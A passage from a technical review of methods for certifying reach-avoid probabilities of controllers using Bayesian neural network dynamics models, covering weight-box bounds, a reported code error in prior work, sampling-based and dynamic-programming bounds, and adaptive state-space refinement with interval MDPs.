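Going from 2.58 to 4.06 standard deviations makes the output box about 3σ wider in every coordinate. If σ were 0.01 for the puck, the box would become 0.03 wider, or one and a half position cells. It would then touch more cells, and the algorithm rejects the weight box if even one of them has a low value. If σ is much smaller than a cell, the wider box touches few additional cells, if any.

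In the four-cell example, a horizon of fifty steps with one state variable requires ±3.72 standard deviations, which widens the margin from ±0.26 to ±0.37. The weight box from 1.3 to 1.5 then sends cell C to a range that starts at 2.93, just below the goal, and the box from 1.5 to 1.7 sends it to a range that ends at 5.07, just above the goal. The other two boxes had already failed, so C's bound drops from 0.945 to 0. Smaller cells would solve the problem, but a finer grid requires more computation.

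The interval can vary by cell and time step because the proof applies to each separately. An implementation can therefore compute each bound with both a narrow and a wide interval and keep the higher result. Cells near obstacles or at the edge of the goal could then use narrow intervals, and cells in open space could use wide ones.

### The published averages against the ceiling

For the optimised V1 policy, Wicker and colleagues report an average bound of 0.789 and coverage of 0.808. These figures exceed the one-step ceiling unless goal cells make up a large share of the covered states.

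The results for the learned policy on the same layout make this explanation untenable. Let g be the share of goal cells among all states. If every other covered state were only one step from the goal and lost nothing except the noise factor, the average for the optimised policy would be

$$g + (0.808 - g)\times 0.961 = 0.776 + 0.039\,g .$$

This reaches 0.789 only if g is at least about 0.33, or 0.30 after allowing for rounding in the published figures. But g cannot exceed 0.212, the learned policy's average bound, because goal cells alone contribute g to that average. The journal version by Wicker and colleagues defines the average as the mean across all states for both policies. Goal cells therefore cannot explain the result unless the two averages cover different states or different goals.

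Many states also need more than one step to reach the goal. An action changes the puck's velocity first and its position only at the following step, so a puck at rest outside the goal needs at least two. The bound from such a state is at most 0.923, which makes the reported average even harder to reach.

The averages for the other two layouts are compatible with the ceiling, although the optimised V2 policy's average is within 0.003 of the highest possible without goal cells. The 2021 experiments raise the same doubt as V1 because the ceiling is 0.669 at ten steps, but Wicker and colleagues describe bounds close to 1 for the puck in open space, even for states an order of magnitude of time steps from the goal.

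Three explanations remain plausible:

- The code may leave out the factor $\eta^n$.
- The experiments may have used a value of η closer to 1 than the stated 0.99. For V1, η would have to be at least 0.992 if all covered states outside the goal were one step away, and about 0.998 if they were five steps away.
- The averages for optimised policies may come from the score used to choose actions. That score averages the lowest table value over 250 sampled weight vectors and contains no noise factor.

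The arithmetic is consistent with both explanations, but the code that Wicker and colleagues released should show which is correct. If the experiments used a larger η and a correspondingly wider interval, the bounds are valid as reported. If they omitted the factor, the bounds are too high, by about half for a state ten steps away. Rerunning the certification with wider noise intervals might recover most of the difference, depending on the size of σ.

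### Rounding down at every step

Even without noise, the bound can decline quickly because the table stores one value per cell. In one example, the state is the distance to the goal, and each cell is one unit wide, so cell 1 covers distances from 0 to 1, cell 2 from 1 to 2, and so on. The posterior contains two weight vectors. One has probability 0.9 and brings the system 1.5 units closer per step, and the other has probability 0.1 and brings it 0.5 units closer. The goal is deep enough that the system cannot overshoot it. Since every step brings the system at least 0.5 units closer, it is certain to reach the goal from cell 10 within 20 steps.

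The fast weights move the system from cell 10 to distances between 7.5 and 8.5, which lie in cells 8 and 9. The algorithm uses the lower of the two cells' values, which is cell 9's, so it treats a move of one and a half cells as a move of one.

The slow weights take the system from cell 10 to distances between 8.5 and 9.5, which lie in cells 9 and 10. The lowest value is now that of cell 10 itself. The rule of thumb sets the threshold to the value of cell 9, which is higher, so the algorithm rejects the slow weights and counts them as failures, although they also bring the system closer to the goal.

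The bound is 0.9 for cell 1, 0.81 for cell 2, 0.729 for cell 3 and 0.349 for cell 10. More time does not raise these bounds, because the algorithm discards the slow weights again at every step.

A better rule multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the lowest value that it leads to, and adds up the results. In the example, this gives

$$K_k(j) = 0.9\,K_{k+1}(j-1) + 0.1\,K_{k+1}(j),$$

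where j is the number of the cell. The table compares the two rules for cell 10.

| Horizon | Bound with one threshold | Bound with separate values | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.349 | above 0.999 |
| 12 | 0.349 | 0.889 | above 0.999 |
| 15 | 0.349 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.349 | above 0.999 | 1 |

With separate values, a slow step only causes a delay, which a longer horizon makes up for. The proof of correctness still holds because the true value for each weight vector is at least the lowest value in its output box. The extra computation is negligible, since the algorithm already looks up these values to decide which boxes to accept. For a continuous posterior, the weight boxes must still be disjoint.

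The general formula in the reach-avoid papers allows many thresholds and comes close to this rule if they are finely spaced. Wicker and colleagues write out the algorithm with a single threshold for simplicity, so the experiments may have used more than one.

Separate values do not remove the loss from using the lowest value in each output box. At a horizon of 10, the bound is still 0.349 because only one cell of movement counts per fast step. If a step covers d cells in this kind of example, the number that count is d rounded down. This loses a third of the movement for d = 1.5 but less than 5% for d = 10.5. For d below 1, no movement counts, which is why a single step has to carry every state out of its cell. Uncertainty about the weights and the noise widens the output boxes and further reduces the movement that counts.

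Smaller cells reduce this loss, but halving their width in four dimensions multiplies their number by 16. The rounding does the most damage near obstacles, where an output box that touches one unsafe cell has a lowest value of 0. That zero can then spread to cells farther from the goal. This may be why the states directly behind the puck's obstacle in the 2021 experiments got a bound of 0.

### Multiplying and adding the losses

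Suppose a task requires N successful steps and each succeeds with probability at least p. Two common lower bounds on the probability that all of them succeed are the product bound, $p^N$, and the union bound, $1 - N(1-p)$, which adds up the failure probabilities.

| p | Steps | Product bound | Union bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.605 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
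| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.368 | 0 |

The union bound is never the larger of the two. To prove this, write q = 1 − p. For N = 1, both bounds equal 1 − q. If $(1-q)^N \ge 1 - Nq$ holds for some N, multiplying both sides by 1 − q gives

$$(1-q)^{N+1} \ge (1-q)(1-Nq) = 1-(N+1)q+Nq^2 \ge 1-(N+1)q .$$

The inequality therefore holds for every N. The difference is small when Nq is small. Once Nq reaches 1, the union bound is vacuous, but the product bound is still positive.

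The product bound assumes that after any sequence of successful steps, the next step still succeeds with probability at least p. This holds in the BNN model if p is a valid bound for every state the system can be in, because the model draws new weights at each step and the future depends only on the present state. The backward recursion multiplies the losses for the same reason. The union bound needs a weaker assumption, since it uses only the overall probability of failure at each step and holds however the failures are related.

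The difference matters if the system keeps one weight vector for the whole trajectory. For example, there might be 100 equally likely weight vectors, where the first fails only at step 1, the second only at step 2, and so on. Each step fails with probability 0.01, but a run of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.5, which equals the union bound and is lower than the product bound of 0.605. If one vector instead failed at every step and the other 99 never failed, each step would still fail with probability 0.01, but the run would succeed with probability 0.99. The failure probabilities of individual steps therefore cannot determine the probability that a run succeeds when the weights persist.

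Certificates bound the probability with a function instead of a table. Chen and colleagues show that the allowance for each step then accumulates by multiplication or addition, depending on which condition the function satisfies.

With the standard method, certifying a state fifty steps from the goal with probability 0.9 requires the factors from all the steps to multiply to at least 0.9. If widening the noise interval keeps the total noise loss to 1%, the accepted weight boxes must contain an average of about 99.8% of the posterior mass per step. If they contained 97.7% at every step, as for cell B in the four-cell example, the bound after fifty steps would be at most 0.31.

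## Bounding one step of the network over many weights

It is hard to accept 99.8% of the posterior at every step because a box that holds most of the probability for each weight can hold almost none for all of them together. If the posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, a box that extends r standard deviations to either side of the mean in each of $n_w$ weights contains a probability of

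$$\operatorname{erf}(r/\sqrt2)^{\,n_w}.$$

A single weight lies within two standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.954. The probability that all 554 weights of the puck network do so at once is about 6 × 10⁻¹².

The published algorithm centres each box on a random draw from the posterior instead of on the mean, so the box contains much less posterior mass. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has a standard deviation √2 times the weight's own, so the average mass of a randomly centred box is $\operatorname{erf}(r/2)^{n_w}$. The table compares the two choices of centre for 554 weights.

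| Half-width in standard deviations | Centred on the mean | Centred on a random draw (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 3 | 0.22 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |

At r = 3, even a million randomly centred boxes would contain only about 0.005 of the posterior on average, and less if they overlapped.

A network that models more state variables needs more inputs and outputs, and so more weights. With 50 hidden units, a network for a puck in d spatial dimensions has 252d + 50 weights, which is 554 for d = 2 and 1,562 for d = 6, where the system has 12 state variables. A centred box that contains 90% of the posterior needs a half-width of 3.7 standard deviations for the smaller network and 4.0 for the larger one, so the half-width grows slowly. The larger problem is how much a box of that size widens the range of outputs.

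### Why wide boxes give wide outputs

Each output of the puck network is a weighted sum of 50 hidden activations, plus a bias. Suppose that every activation is 0.5 and that each weight in the sum, including the bias, has a posterior standard deviation of s. In a random draw the errors partly cancel, and the output has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{50\times 0.25+1} \approx 3.7\,s .$$

A box of ±4 standard deviations also contains weight vectors whose errors all push the output in the same direction. These vectors shift the output by up to 4s × (50 × 0.5 + 1) = 104s, or 28 times its standard deviation. With 1,000 hidden units, the shift can reach 126 times the output's standard deviation.

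If the output box may extend at most one position cell (0.02) to either side of the prediction, s can be no larger than about 0.0002. The model would then have to predict the next position with a standard deviation of 0.0007 or less. Tighter bound propagation cannot remove this requirement, because the weights in the corners of the weight box produce outputs that far from the prediction. A less certain model would need weight boxes so narrow that they hold almost no probability.

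A union of disjoint boxes solved this problem for the single weight in the four-cell example. For the puck network, halving the intervals of all 554 weights would produce 2⁵⁵⁴, or about 10¹⁶⁷, boxes. Halving the intervals of only 10 of the 50 weights that feed an output produces 1,024 boxes but narrows each output range by only about 10%. A union therefore helps most when a few weights cause most of the uncertainty.

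### An error in the code for adding up boxes

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the code released with the 2020 weight-box method overstates the accepted mass. The method as described adds up the masses of whole boxes, but the code merges the accepted intervals for each weight separately and then multiplies the resulting probabilities.

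Suppose there are two weights, each equally likely to be low or high, and the algorithm has accepted one box where both are low and another where both are high. These boxes contain half of the posterior. Each weight's accepted intervals cover all its values, so the code would report a mass of 1, although the algorithm has not checked the combinations of one low and one high weight. With more weights, the unchecked combinations make up nearly all of the posterior. Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to review the code without hinting at a problem, and both found the same error.

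The correction undermines the largest claim made for the method, that it certified networks with millions of parameters (Wicker and colleagues, 2020). The largest network that Batten and colleagues re-examined has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, about 1.9 million weights. Its average certified probability with the corrected code was 0.0%.

Batten and colleagues examined only the code for single predictions. The 2021 reach-avoid experiments also combined weight boxes with Gaussian posteriors, so their code needs the same check. If it merges intervals weight by weight, the 2021 bounds are too high. The network for the puck in open space had 64 hidden units and 708 weights. A randomly centred box would have to extend about 5.7 standard deviations from its centre to contain 96% of the network's posterior on average, so the reported bound of 0.960 is plausible only if the posterior was very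 narrow.

### Posteriors made of samples

This error cannot occur when the posterior is a list of sampled weight vectors, because the accepted mass is then the share of vectors that pass. Wicker and colleagues used such lists in their main 2023 experiments, running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to obtain 500 vectors for layouts V1 and V2 and 250 for Zigzag. With every weight fixed, bound propagation has to cover only the cell and the range of actions, so the output boxes are much narrower.

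The resulting guarantee covers a model that picks one of the 500 sampled networks at random at each step. This is a legitimate model of the dynamics, but it only approximates the posterior that the samples came from. If 500 independent draws all pass a test that was fixed in advance, up to 0.6% of the full posterior could still fail it, at 95% confidence. A success rate of 99.4% per step gives a success probability of only 0.74 over fifty steps. Establishing a rate of 99.8% per step at the same confidence would take about 1,500 independent draws without a failure. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would need more because its draws are correlated.

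### Tests of depth, width and sampling

Wicker and colleagues tested the effect of network depth on one half of the V1 state space, using networks with 12 units per hidden layer. The average lower bound was 0.811 with one hidden layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. The training losses were roughly equal and the learned policies looked similar, so most of the decline probably comes from the certification.

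Depth loosens the bounds because interval propagation treats the units of a layer as if they could all take their worst values at once. The next layer's bounds then have to cover combinations of activations that no single state and weight vector can produce, and each further layer loosens them more. The number of weights alone does not explain the looseness, since the three-layer network has 448 weights, fewer than the 554 in the main experiments.

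More sampling raised the three-layer average to 0.867 and increased the runtime by a factor of 1.5. Many states that previously had a bound of 0 now had bounds above 0.6. The first three-layer average was therefore low partly because too few weights were examined. The new average is higher than the one-layer result, but Wicker and colleagues report no one-layer run with the same extra sampling, so it is unknown how much depth still lowers the bounds.

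The width test used up to 1,000 hidden units on a 12-dimensional version of the puck. The largest network has at least 21,000 weights, and more if 12 is the number of state variables alone or of spatial dimensions. The width test, like the 48-dimensional test, covered only one step toward a nearby goal.

For the car robot, Wicker and colleagues varied the number and width of the sampled boxes over a single step. More samples raised the bound considerably. Wider boxes raised it too, but they warn that boxes can become too wide, because the output enclosure loosens. The car's network has about 6,300 weights, so a randomly centred box contains an average of 8% of the posterior at ±5 standard deviations and 87% at ±6. Extra samples could raise the bound substantially in that narrow range of widths. The merging error would also produce a large gain, since each new draw would widen the accepted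 range of every weight.

### Growing each box until it fails

Batten and colleagues replace fixed-size boxes with boxes that grow. Their first algorithm starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector and checks it by bound propagation. If the box passes, the algorithm tries two times the original width, then three times, and so on until a check fails, and keeps the last box that passed.

The second algorithm also uses the gradient of the tested output with respect to each weight. If raising a weight moves the output away from the unsafe boundary, the box grows faster upward than downward in that weight. If a weight has no effect on the output, the box grows faster in both directions.

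The table shows the average certified probability for image classifiers. All methods used the same number of bound propagations per image. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

| Network | Fixed boxes | Even growth | Growth guided by gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one layer of 128 units | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 units | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
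| MNIST, two layers of 512 units | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 units | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The gains are large for one hidden layer and small for two. A larger box of weights still contains more probability mass but gives wider output bounds, and Batten and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms remain extremely sensitive to the number of weights.

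They tested only single predictions, but growing the boxes evenly would fit directly into the reach-avoid recursion. Gradient guidance may help less in that recursion. A classifier's output has to stay on one side of a boundary, but a goal region has boundaries on all sides, so a weight change that moves the puck away from one edge moves it toward the opposite one. Starting one of the boxes at the posterior mean would be another simple improvement. If it extended ±4 standard deviations, that box would contain 0.97 of the puck network's posterior, instead of an average of 0.07.

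### Averaging over weights instead of enclosing them

The exact recursion averages over the weights separately for each state. Weight boxes are stricter because every weight in a box must work for every state in the cell. In the example on the line, suppose the weight has a standard deviation of 0.3 and there is no noise. A state at the left edge of cell C reaches the goal if the weight is at least 1, and a state at the right edge avoids overshooting if the weight is at most 2. Each has a success probability of 0.952, and the states in between have higher ones. But only weights between 1 and 2 work for the whole cell, so no collection of weight boxes can certify more than the probability of that interval, which is 0.904.

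*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) bounds the average directly. For each layer, the method chooses a function that estimates the expected final result from that layer's activations. It then computes the most by which each layer's estimate can be too low and adds these errors to the bound. With perfect estimates, the bound is exact. The experiments on BNNs use linear functions, which are easy to optimise but less accurate.

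On MNIST networks from the 2020 work, this raised the share of images with a certified classification from 60.2% to 74.6% for one layer of 512 units. It took about 520 seconds longer than bound propagation, which took 16 seconds. For two layers of 1,024 units, the share rose only from 39.4% to 42.4%.

The method requires bounded weights, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each Gaussian at three standard deviations. By the formula for box mass, the remaining region contains less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original posterior's probability, even for their smallest MNIST network, which has about 102,000 weights. Truncation barely changes the distribution of any single weight, so a user could adopt the truncated posterior as the model, but the guarantee would then not cover the original posterior.

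Wicker and colleagues describe these bounds as tighter than their own but requiring computation that grows exponentially with the state dimension. In Berrada and colleagues' derivation, the computation grows as $3^d$ for d class labels because of the softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. A dynamics model has no softmax, so the computation in a reach-avoid calculation would instead depend on how the method represents the table of values at the next time step.

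Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, handle the whole Gaussian posterior without truncation. They treat the layers of the network like time steps and work backward from the output:

$$V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb E_{W_{k-1}}\big[V_k\big(\phi_k(W_{k-1}(z,1)^{\mathsf T})\big)\big].$$

Here z is the vector of activations entering a layer, $W_{k-1}$ contains that layer's random weights and biases, and $\phi_k$ is the activation function. For a fixed z, the weighted sums are exactly Gaussian, so random deviations in individual weights partly cancel, as they do in the real network. For the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the expected output has a closed form. The method bounds the result above and below with piecewise linear functions and passes these to the preceding layer.

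Adams and colleagues compared the two methods on Kin8nm, a dataset on the motion of an eight-link robot arm. The table shows the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the expected output. The figures for Berrada and colleagues' method are for weights cut off at three standard deviations.

| Hidden layers and units | Input radius | BNN-DP | Berrada and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
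| 1 × 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 6.0 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 69 | 22 million |

With one hidden layer, the BNN-DP gap hardly changes between 64 and 512 units, which is what a model with more state variables needs. Depth is still a problem, because the gap grows to 69 with three layers even though the input region is only a twentieth as wide.

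The reach-avoid recursion needs the expected value of $V_{k+1}$, a non-linear function of the next state, so a narrow range for the expected next state is not enough. If half the weights send a puck to the left of a gap between two obstacles and half send it to the right, its average position is in the gap even though every trajectory hits an obstacle. BNN-DP can handle such non-linear functions by dividing the output space into regions and bounding the probability of each. It does this for image classifiers, where its advantage was smaller. For fully connected networks, it certified input changes 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as Berrada and colleagues' method did.

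Speed may also limit the use of BNN-DP, which took an average of 13 seconds on Kin8nm with an eight-core processor. If that is the time for one input region, one time step on the puck's grid of 30,625 cells would take nearly five days. Neither reach-avoid paper uses BNN-DP or Berrada and colleagues' method, and the experiments published with those methods cover only single predictions.

### Sampling the outputs

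The number of weights stops mattering if a statistical guarantee is acceptable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample inputs and weights together, run the network on them and enclose the outputs in a polytope whose L faces have fixed directions. With probability at least 1 − β, the polytope misses at most a fraction ε of the output distribution if the number of samples is at least

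$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta + n + L\Big),$$

where n is the number of outputs. A box in four dimensions has eight faces, so ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶ require about 41,000 samples, whether the network has 500 weights or five million. Certifying the puck takes about 1.5 million such bounds, and β = 10⁻⁹ would keep the total probability of an error below 0.2%. This raises the number of samples only to about 52,000.

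Zhang and colleagues also bound the average over only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 25%. The main term of this error bound shrinks as N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n is the number of outputs. Halving it takes 16 times as many samples for four outputs and 4,096 times as many for twelve.

Their experiments cover regression and classification, not trajectories. In a multi-step certificate, choosing inputs at random would cause a further problem because ε is an average over the states in a cell, so a small group of states could miss the polytope every time. The backward recursion needs a bound that holds for every state, since the controlled system may enter the cell at those points. Sampling only the weights and using bound propagation for the cell would avoid this problem, but bound propagation gives looser enclosures in deep networks.

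## Dividing the state space finely only where it matters

The puck's grid is equally fine in open space, where neighbouring states have nearly the same chance of success, and beside an obstacle, where a small shift can decide the outcome. Adaptive refinement starts with a few large cells and splits only those whose bounds are too loose. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) applies it to neural network dynamics with fixed weights and Gaussian noise. At each step, a strategy picks one of a few actions, each with its own network for predicting the next state.

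### Bounding the probability of moving between cells

The method replaces the system with an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite model whose transition probabilities lie in known intervals. The model has one state for each cell and one for everything outside the safe region.

To compute the intervals, Adams and colleagues first rescale the coordinates so that the noise is independent with standard deviation 1 in each. If the network predicts the point z, the next state is Gaussian around z. The probability that it lands in a cell q′ with sides from $a_l$ to $b_l$ is

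$$g(z)=\prod_{l=1}^{n}\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{z_l-a_l}{\sqrt2}\right)-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{z_l-b_l}{\sqrt2}\right)\right].$$

The prediction z varies across the starting cell. Bound propagation gives two linear functions, one that lies below the network's output everywhere in the cell and one that lies above it. A linear function reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of the cell, so evaluating both functions at the $2^n$ corners gives a box that contains every possible z. Each factor of g is largest when $z_l$ is closest to the middle of the destination cell's side and smallest when it is farthest from it. Choosing each $z_l$ separately within the box therefore gives valid upper and lower bounds on g.

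Suppose that in one dimension the predictions run from 0 to 1 and the destination cell from 1 to 3. The transition probability is 0.157 for a prediction of 0 and 0.477 for a prediction of 1. If splitting the starting cell also halves the range of predictions, the transition probability runs from 0.157 to 0.302 for one new cell and from 0.302 to 0.477 for the other. The uncertainty compounds across dimensions, so if all five coordinates of a system had the original interval of 0.157 to 0.477, the upper bound on the transition probability would be about 260 times the lower bound.

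The lower bound on a cell's value uses the worst distribution the intervals allow, and the upper bound uses the best. Suppose a cell leads to the goal with probability 0.3 to 0.6, to a cell of value 0.5 with probability 0.2 to 0.5, and to an obstacle with probability 0.1 to 0.4. The worst distribution that adds up to 1 puts 0.4 on the obstacle and 0.3 on each of the others, for a value of 0.45. The best puts 0.6 on the goal, 0.3 on the middle cell and 0.1 on the obstacle, for a value of 0.75. Repeating this calculation backward in time gives each cell a lower bound $\check p(q)$ and an upper bound $\hat p(q)$ on the probability of success. Adams and colleagues set no time limit in their specifications, but stopping after N backward steps would give bounds for a horizon of N steps.

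This calculation includes the tails of the Gaussian, so its bound, unlike the BNN method's, does not shrink by a factor of $\eta^n$ at every step.

### Choosing which cells to split

In each round, the algorithm splits a fixed number of cells with the highest scores. The score is

$$\theta(q)=\big(\hat p(q)-\check p(q)\big)\sum_{a}\sum_{q'}\Delta_a(q',q),$$

where $\Delta_a(q',q)$ is the width of the interval for the probability of moving from q′ to q under action a. The printed formula has $\check p(q)-\hat p(q)$ as its first factor. This must be a sign error, because that factor is never positive and would rank the most uncertain cells last.

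A cell scores highly if its value and how often the system enters it are both uncertain. Its loose bounds then loosen those of many other cells. However, a cell that the system can start in but almost never enters scores close to 0, even if its bounds are 0 and 1. Choosing a few cells to split in each round based only on the gap between their bounds would avoid missing such cells.

To choose the direction of the cut, the algorithm applies the linear bounds to the cell's edges and computes the ratio of each edge's new length to its old length. It cuts across the dimension with the largest ratio, because differences between states grow most in that direction.

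As printed, this rule ignores how narrow the cell already is. If a network doubles differences in one variable and preserves them in another, the ratios stay at 2 and 1 however narrow the cell becomes, so the algorithm always cuts the first variable and never the second. Multiplying each ratio by the cell's current width in that variable would fix this.

### Results in two, three and five dimensions

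Adams and colleagues ran three experiments on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

| State variables | Networks | Actions | Final cells | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 layers of 20 units | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 | 4 layers of 50 units | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 layers of 100 units | 3 | about 15,000 | about 2 hours |

The three-dimensional system is a car that must get past an obstacle. The algorithm kept large cells where the outcome was clear and concentrated small ones around the obstacle's corners. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed about five times as many cells. The saving in computation can be larger than fivefold, because an IMDP has an interval for every pair of cells and every action, and a fifth of the cells gives a twenty-fifth of the pairs.

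The five-dimensional result is the largest of the three, but only two of its variables range from −2 to 2, while the other three range from −0.4 to 0.4. A uniform grid with 43 intervals in each wide dimension and 2 in each narrow one would have 14,792 cells, about as many as the refined partition. If all five variables had the wide range, a partition with the same average cell size would have about 1.9 million cells, 125 times as many, and 15,625 times as many pairs of cells.

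The noise figures for this experiment also look wrong. The paper lists a variance of 0.05 in every coordinate, which is a standard deviation of 0.22. With that much noise, the next state would stay inside all three narrow ranges with probability at most 0.80, even if the controller aimed for the middle of each. No state outside the goal could have a higher chance of success, yet Adams and colleagues report almost certain success from a large part of the space. The results make sense if 0.05 is the standard deviation, because the edges of the narrow ranges would then be eight standard deviations from the middle.

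### Earlier and newer forms of refinement

Engineers used adaptive grids for stochastic systems before applying them to neural networks. *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2013) splits cells according to how quickly the transition probabilities change inside them. On a gene regulation model with three variables, the algorithm produced 15,236 cells, but the error bound was still 7.68, or 1.94 with a sharper formula, and both values are uninformative because the error in a probability can't exceed 1.

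In the same model, the error bound depended strongly on the shape of the cells. One variable had a range of 13, and the other two had ranges of about 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing every range into four gave 64 cells and an error bound of 1,577, while dividing only the longest range gave 41 cells and a bound of 90.

Dutreix and Coogan's *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses the specification to decide which cells to split. The algorithm follows likely paths from each undecided cell and scores each cell along the way by the path's probability times the gap between the bounds. It then halves the chosen cells along their longest side. On a two-dimensional system, it reached 3,531 cells in just under two hours, with at most 13% of the area undecided. Their older method, which split every undecided cell, had 21% undecided after three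 hours.

The tool *StocHy* (2019) used adaptive refinement to handle models with up to 12 continuous variables, but Dutreix and Coogan point out that its interval method applies only to linear systems.

Recent work also reduces the computation needed for each refinement. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) divides a cell into smaller pieces, bounds the transitions from each piece and combines the results, so the finite model gains no states. For neural networks, this could tighten bound propagation without enlarging the table of values. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) splits only the cells connected to a failure and reuses the rest. In a two-dimensional example without noise, the partition grew from 300 to 358 cells, and the first run took 69 seconds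 and the second 21. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (2026) refines timed models only where the search requires it and is up to 108 times faster than an earlier method, but it gains little when refinement already takes little computation.

In *NNSynth*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) reduce the number of actions instead. A trained neural network proposes an action for each cell, and the algorithm considers only similar actions. They report speedups of more than 50 or even 100 times in high-dimensional systems. For a BNN, this could reduce the computation needed to choose a policy, but the state grid would stay the same size.

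### When smaller cells do not tighten the bounds

The error of an IMDP does not always decrease as the cells shrink, although Adams and colleagues write that it decreases monotonically. Dutreix and Coogan explain that splitting a destination cell can give two upper bounds that add up to more than the old one. For example, if the predictions and the destination cell both range from 0 to 1, the upper bound is 0.383. Splitting the cell in half gives each half an upper bound of 0.197, for a total of 0.395. The total is higher because the calculation places the prediction in the middle of both halves at once.

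With Gaussian noise, this problem disappears in the limit if the cells shrink in every dimension. But it can remain when an algorithm divides the random disturbance into pieces and encloses the states that each piece leads to. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, prove that IMDPs built this way need not converge to the true probability, however fine the partition.

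For example, suppose the disturbance has ten equally likely pieces and there are eleven destination cells in a row. The first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on. Cells 1 to 5 have value 0 and the rest have value 1. An IMDP keeps only the probability interval for each cell, which is 0 to 0.1 for the two end cells and 0 to 0.2 for the others. The worst distribution within these intervals puts 0.9 on the cells of value 0, so the bounds on the expected value are 0.1 and 1. With a hundred pieces and 101 cells, of which the first 50 have value 0, the lower bound falls to 0.01.

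Keeping the pieces separate solves the problem, because each piece must then put all its probability on one or both of its own two cells. The bounds are 0.5 and 0.6 with ten pieces and 0.50 and 0.51 with a hundred. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this kind of model, a set-valued MDP, converges. In a one-dimensional temperature problem with a horizon of 20, the set-valued MDP narrowed the gap to within 2% after eight refinements, while the IMDP's gap did not improve.

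The theorem covers systems whose disturbances are bounded and independent over time. This includes a BNN that draws new weights at every step, if the weights count as part of the disturbance and the posterior and noise are cut off at a finite distance. The rule that multiplies each weight box's mass by the lowest value in its output box keeps the weight boxes separate, so it converges if the cells, weight boxes and noise intervals all shrink. Merging the weight boxes into transition intervals would lose this guarantee. Shrinking the boxes in all 554 weights of the puck network is impossible in practice, so convergence is only a theoretical advantage for Gaussian posteriors.

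### Refinement for a Bayesian network

The BNN method of Wicker and colleagues computes only lower bounds, so it does not provide the gap between upper and lower bounds used in the score. A cell with a lower bound of 0 may be impossible to certify at any size, or it may just be too large.

The weight boxes can provide an upper bound as well. Let $m_i$ be the posterior mass of the i-th examined box, and let $R_i(q)$ be the set of cells that its output box touches. Counting all unexamined weights and all noise beyond ±ε as successes gives

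$$U_k(q)=1-\eta^n\sum_i m_i+\eta^n\sum_i m_i\max_{q'\in R_i(q)}U_{k+1}(q').$$

The boxes must again be disjoint, and unsafe states have value 0. With the separate-values rule for the lower bound, the gap is then

$$1-\eta^n\sum_i m_i\;+\;\eta^n\sum_i m_i\Big(\max_{R_i(q)}U_{k+1}-\min_{R_i(q)}K_{k+1}\Big).$$

Splitting cells can shrink only the second part of the gap. If the examined boxes contain 70% of the posterior and $\eta^n$ is 0.961, the gap is at least 0.327 even with infinitely small cells. An algorithm should therefore compare the two parts and examine more weights where the first is larger. For wide Gaussian posteriors, most of the mass remains unexamined, so splitting cells would reduce the gap only slightly.

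A simpler option is to simulate trajectories from each cell and split the cells where the success rate is far above the certified bound. The simulated success rates don't need a guarantee because they are only used to choose where to split, and the lower bound is valid for any partition. The optimised V2 policy would be a good test case, since it usually succeeded in simulation but many states remained uncertified.

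Posteriors made of samples are the easiest case. With 500 sampled weight vectors, the probability of moving from a state to a cell is the average of 500 Gaussian probabilities. An algorithm can remove the noise factor in two ways. It can compute the IMDP interval for each vector and average the lower and upper ends. Or it can find the worst distribution for each vector separately and average the resulting values, which gives tighter bounds but requires repeating the calculation for all 500 vectors at every time step.

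Adams and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to build the five-dimensional IMDPs for fixed weights. Repeating this for 500 weight vectors would take about a month on the same laptop. The puck's network is much smaller and the computations for different vectors can run in parallel, so repeating the construction looks feasible for the four-dimensional puck. But Adams and colleagues only tested fixed weights, so their experiments do not show how well refinement works for a BNN.

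### Why the exponential growth remains

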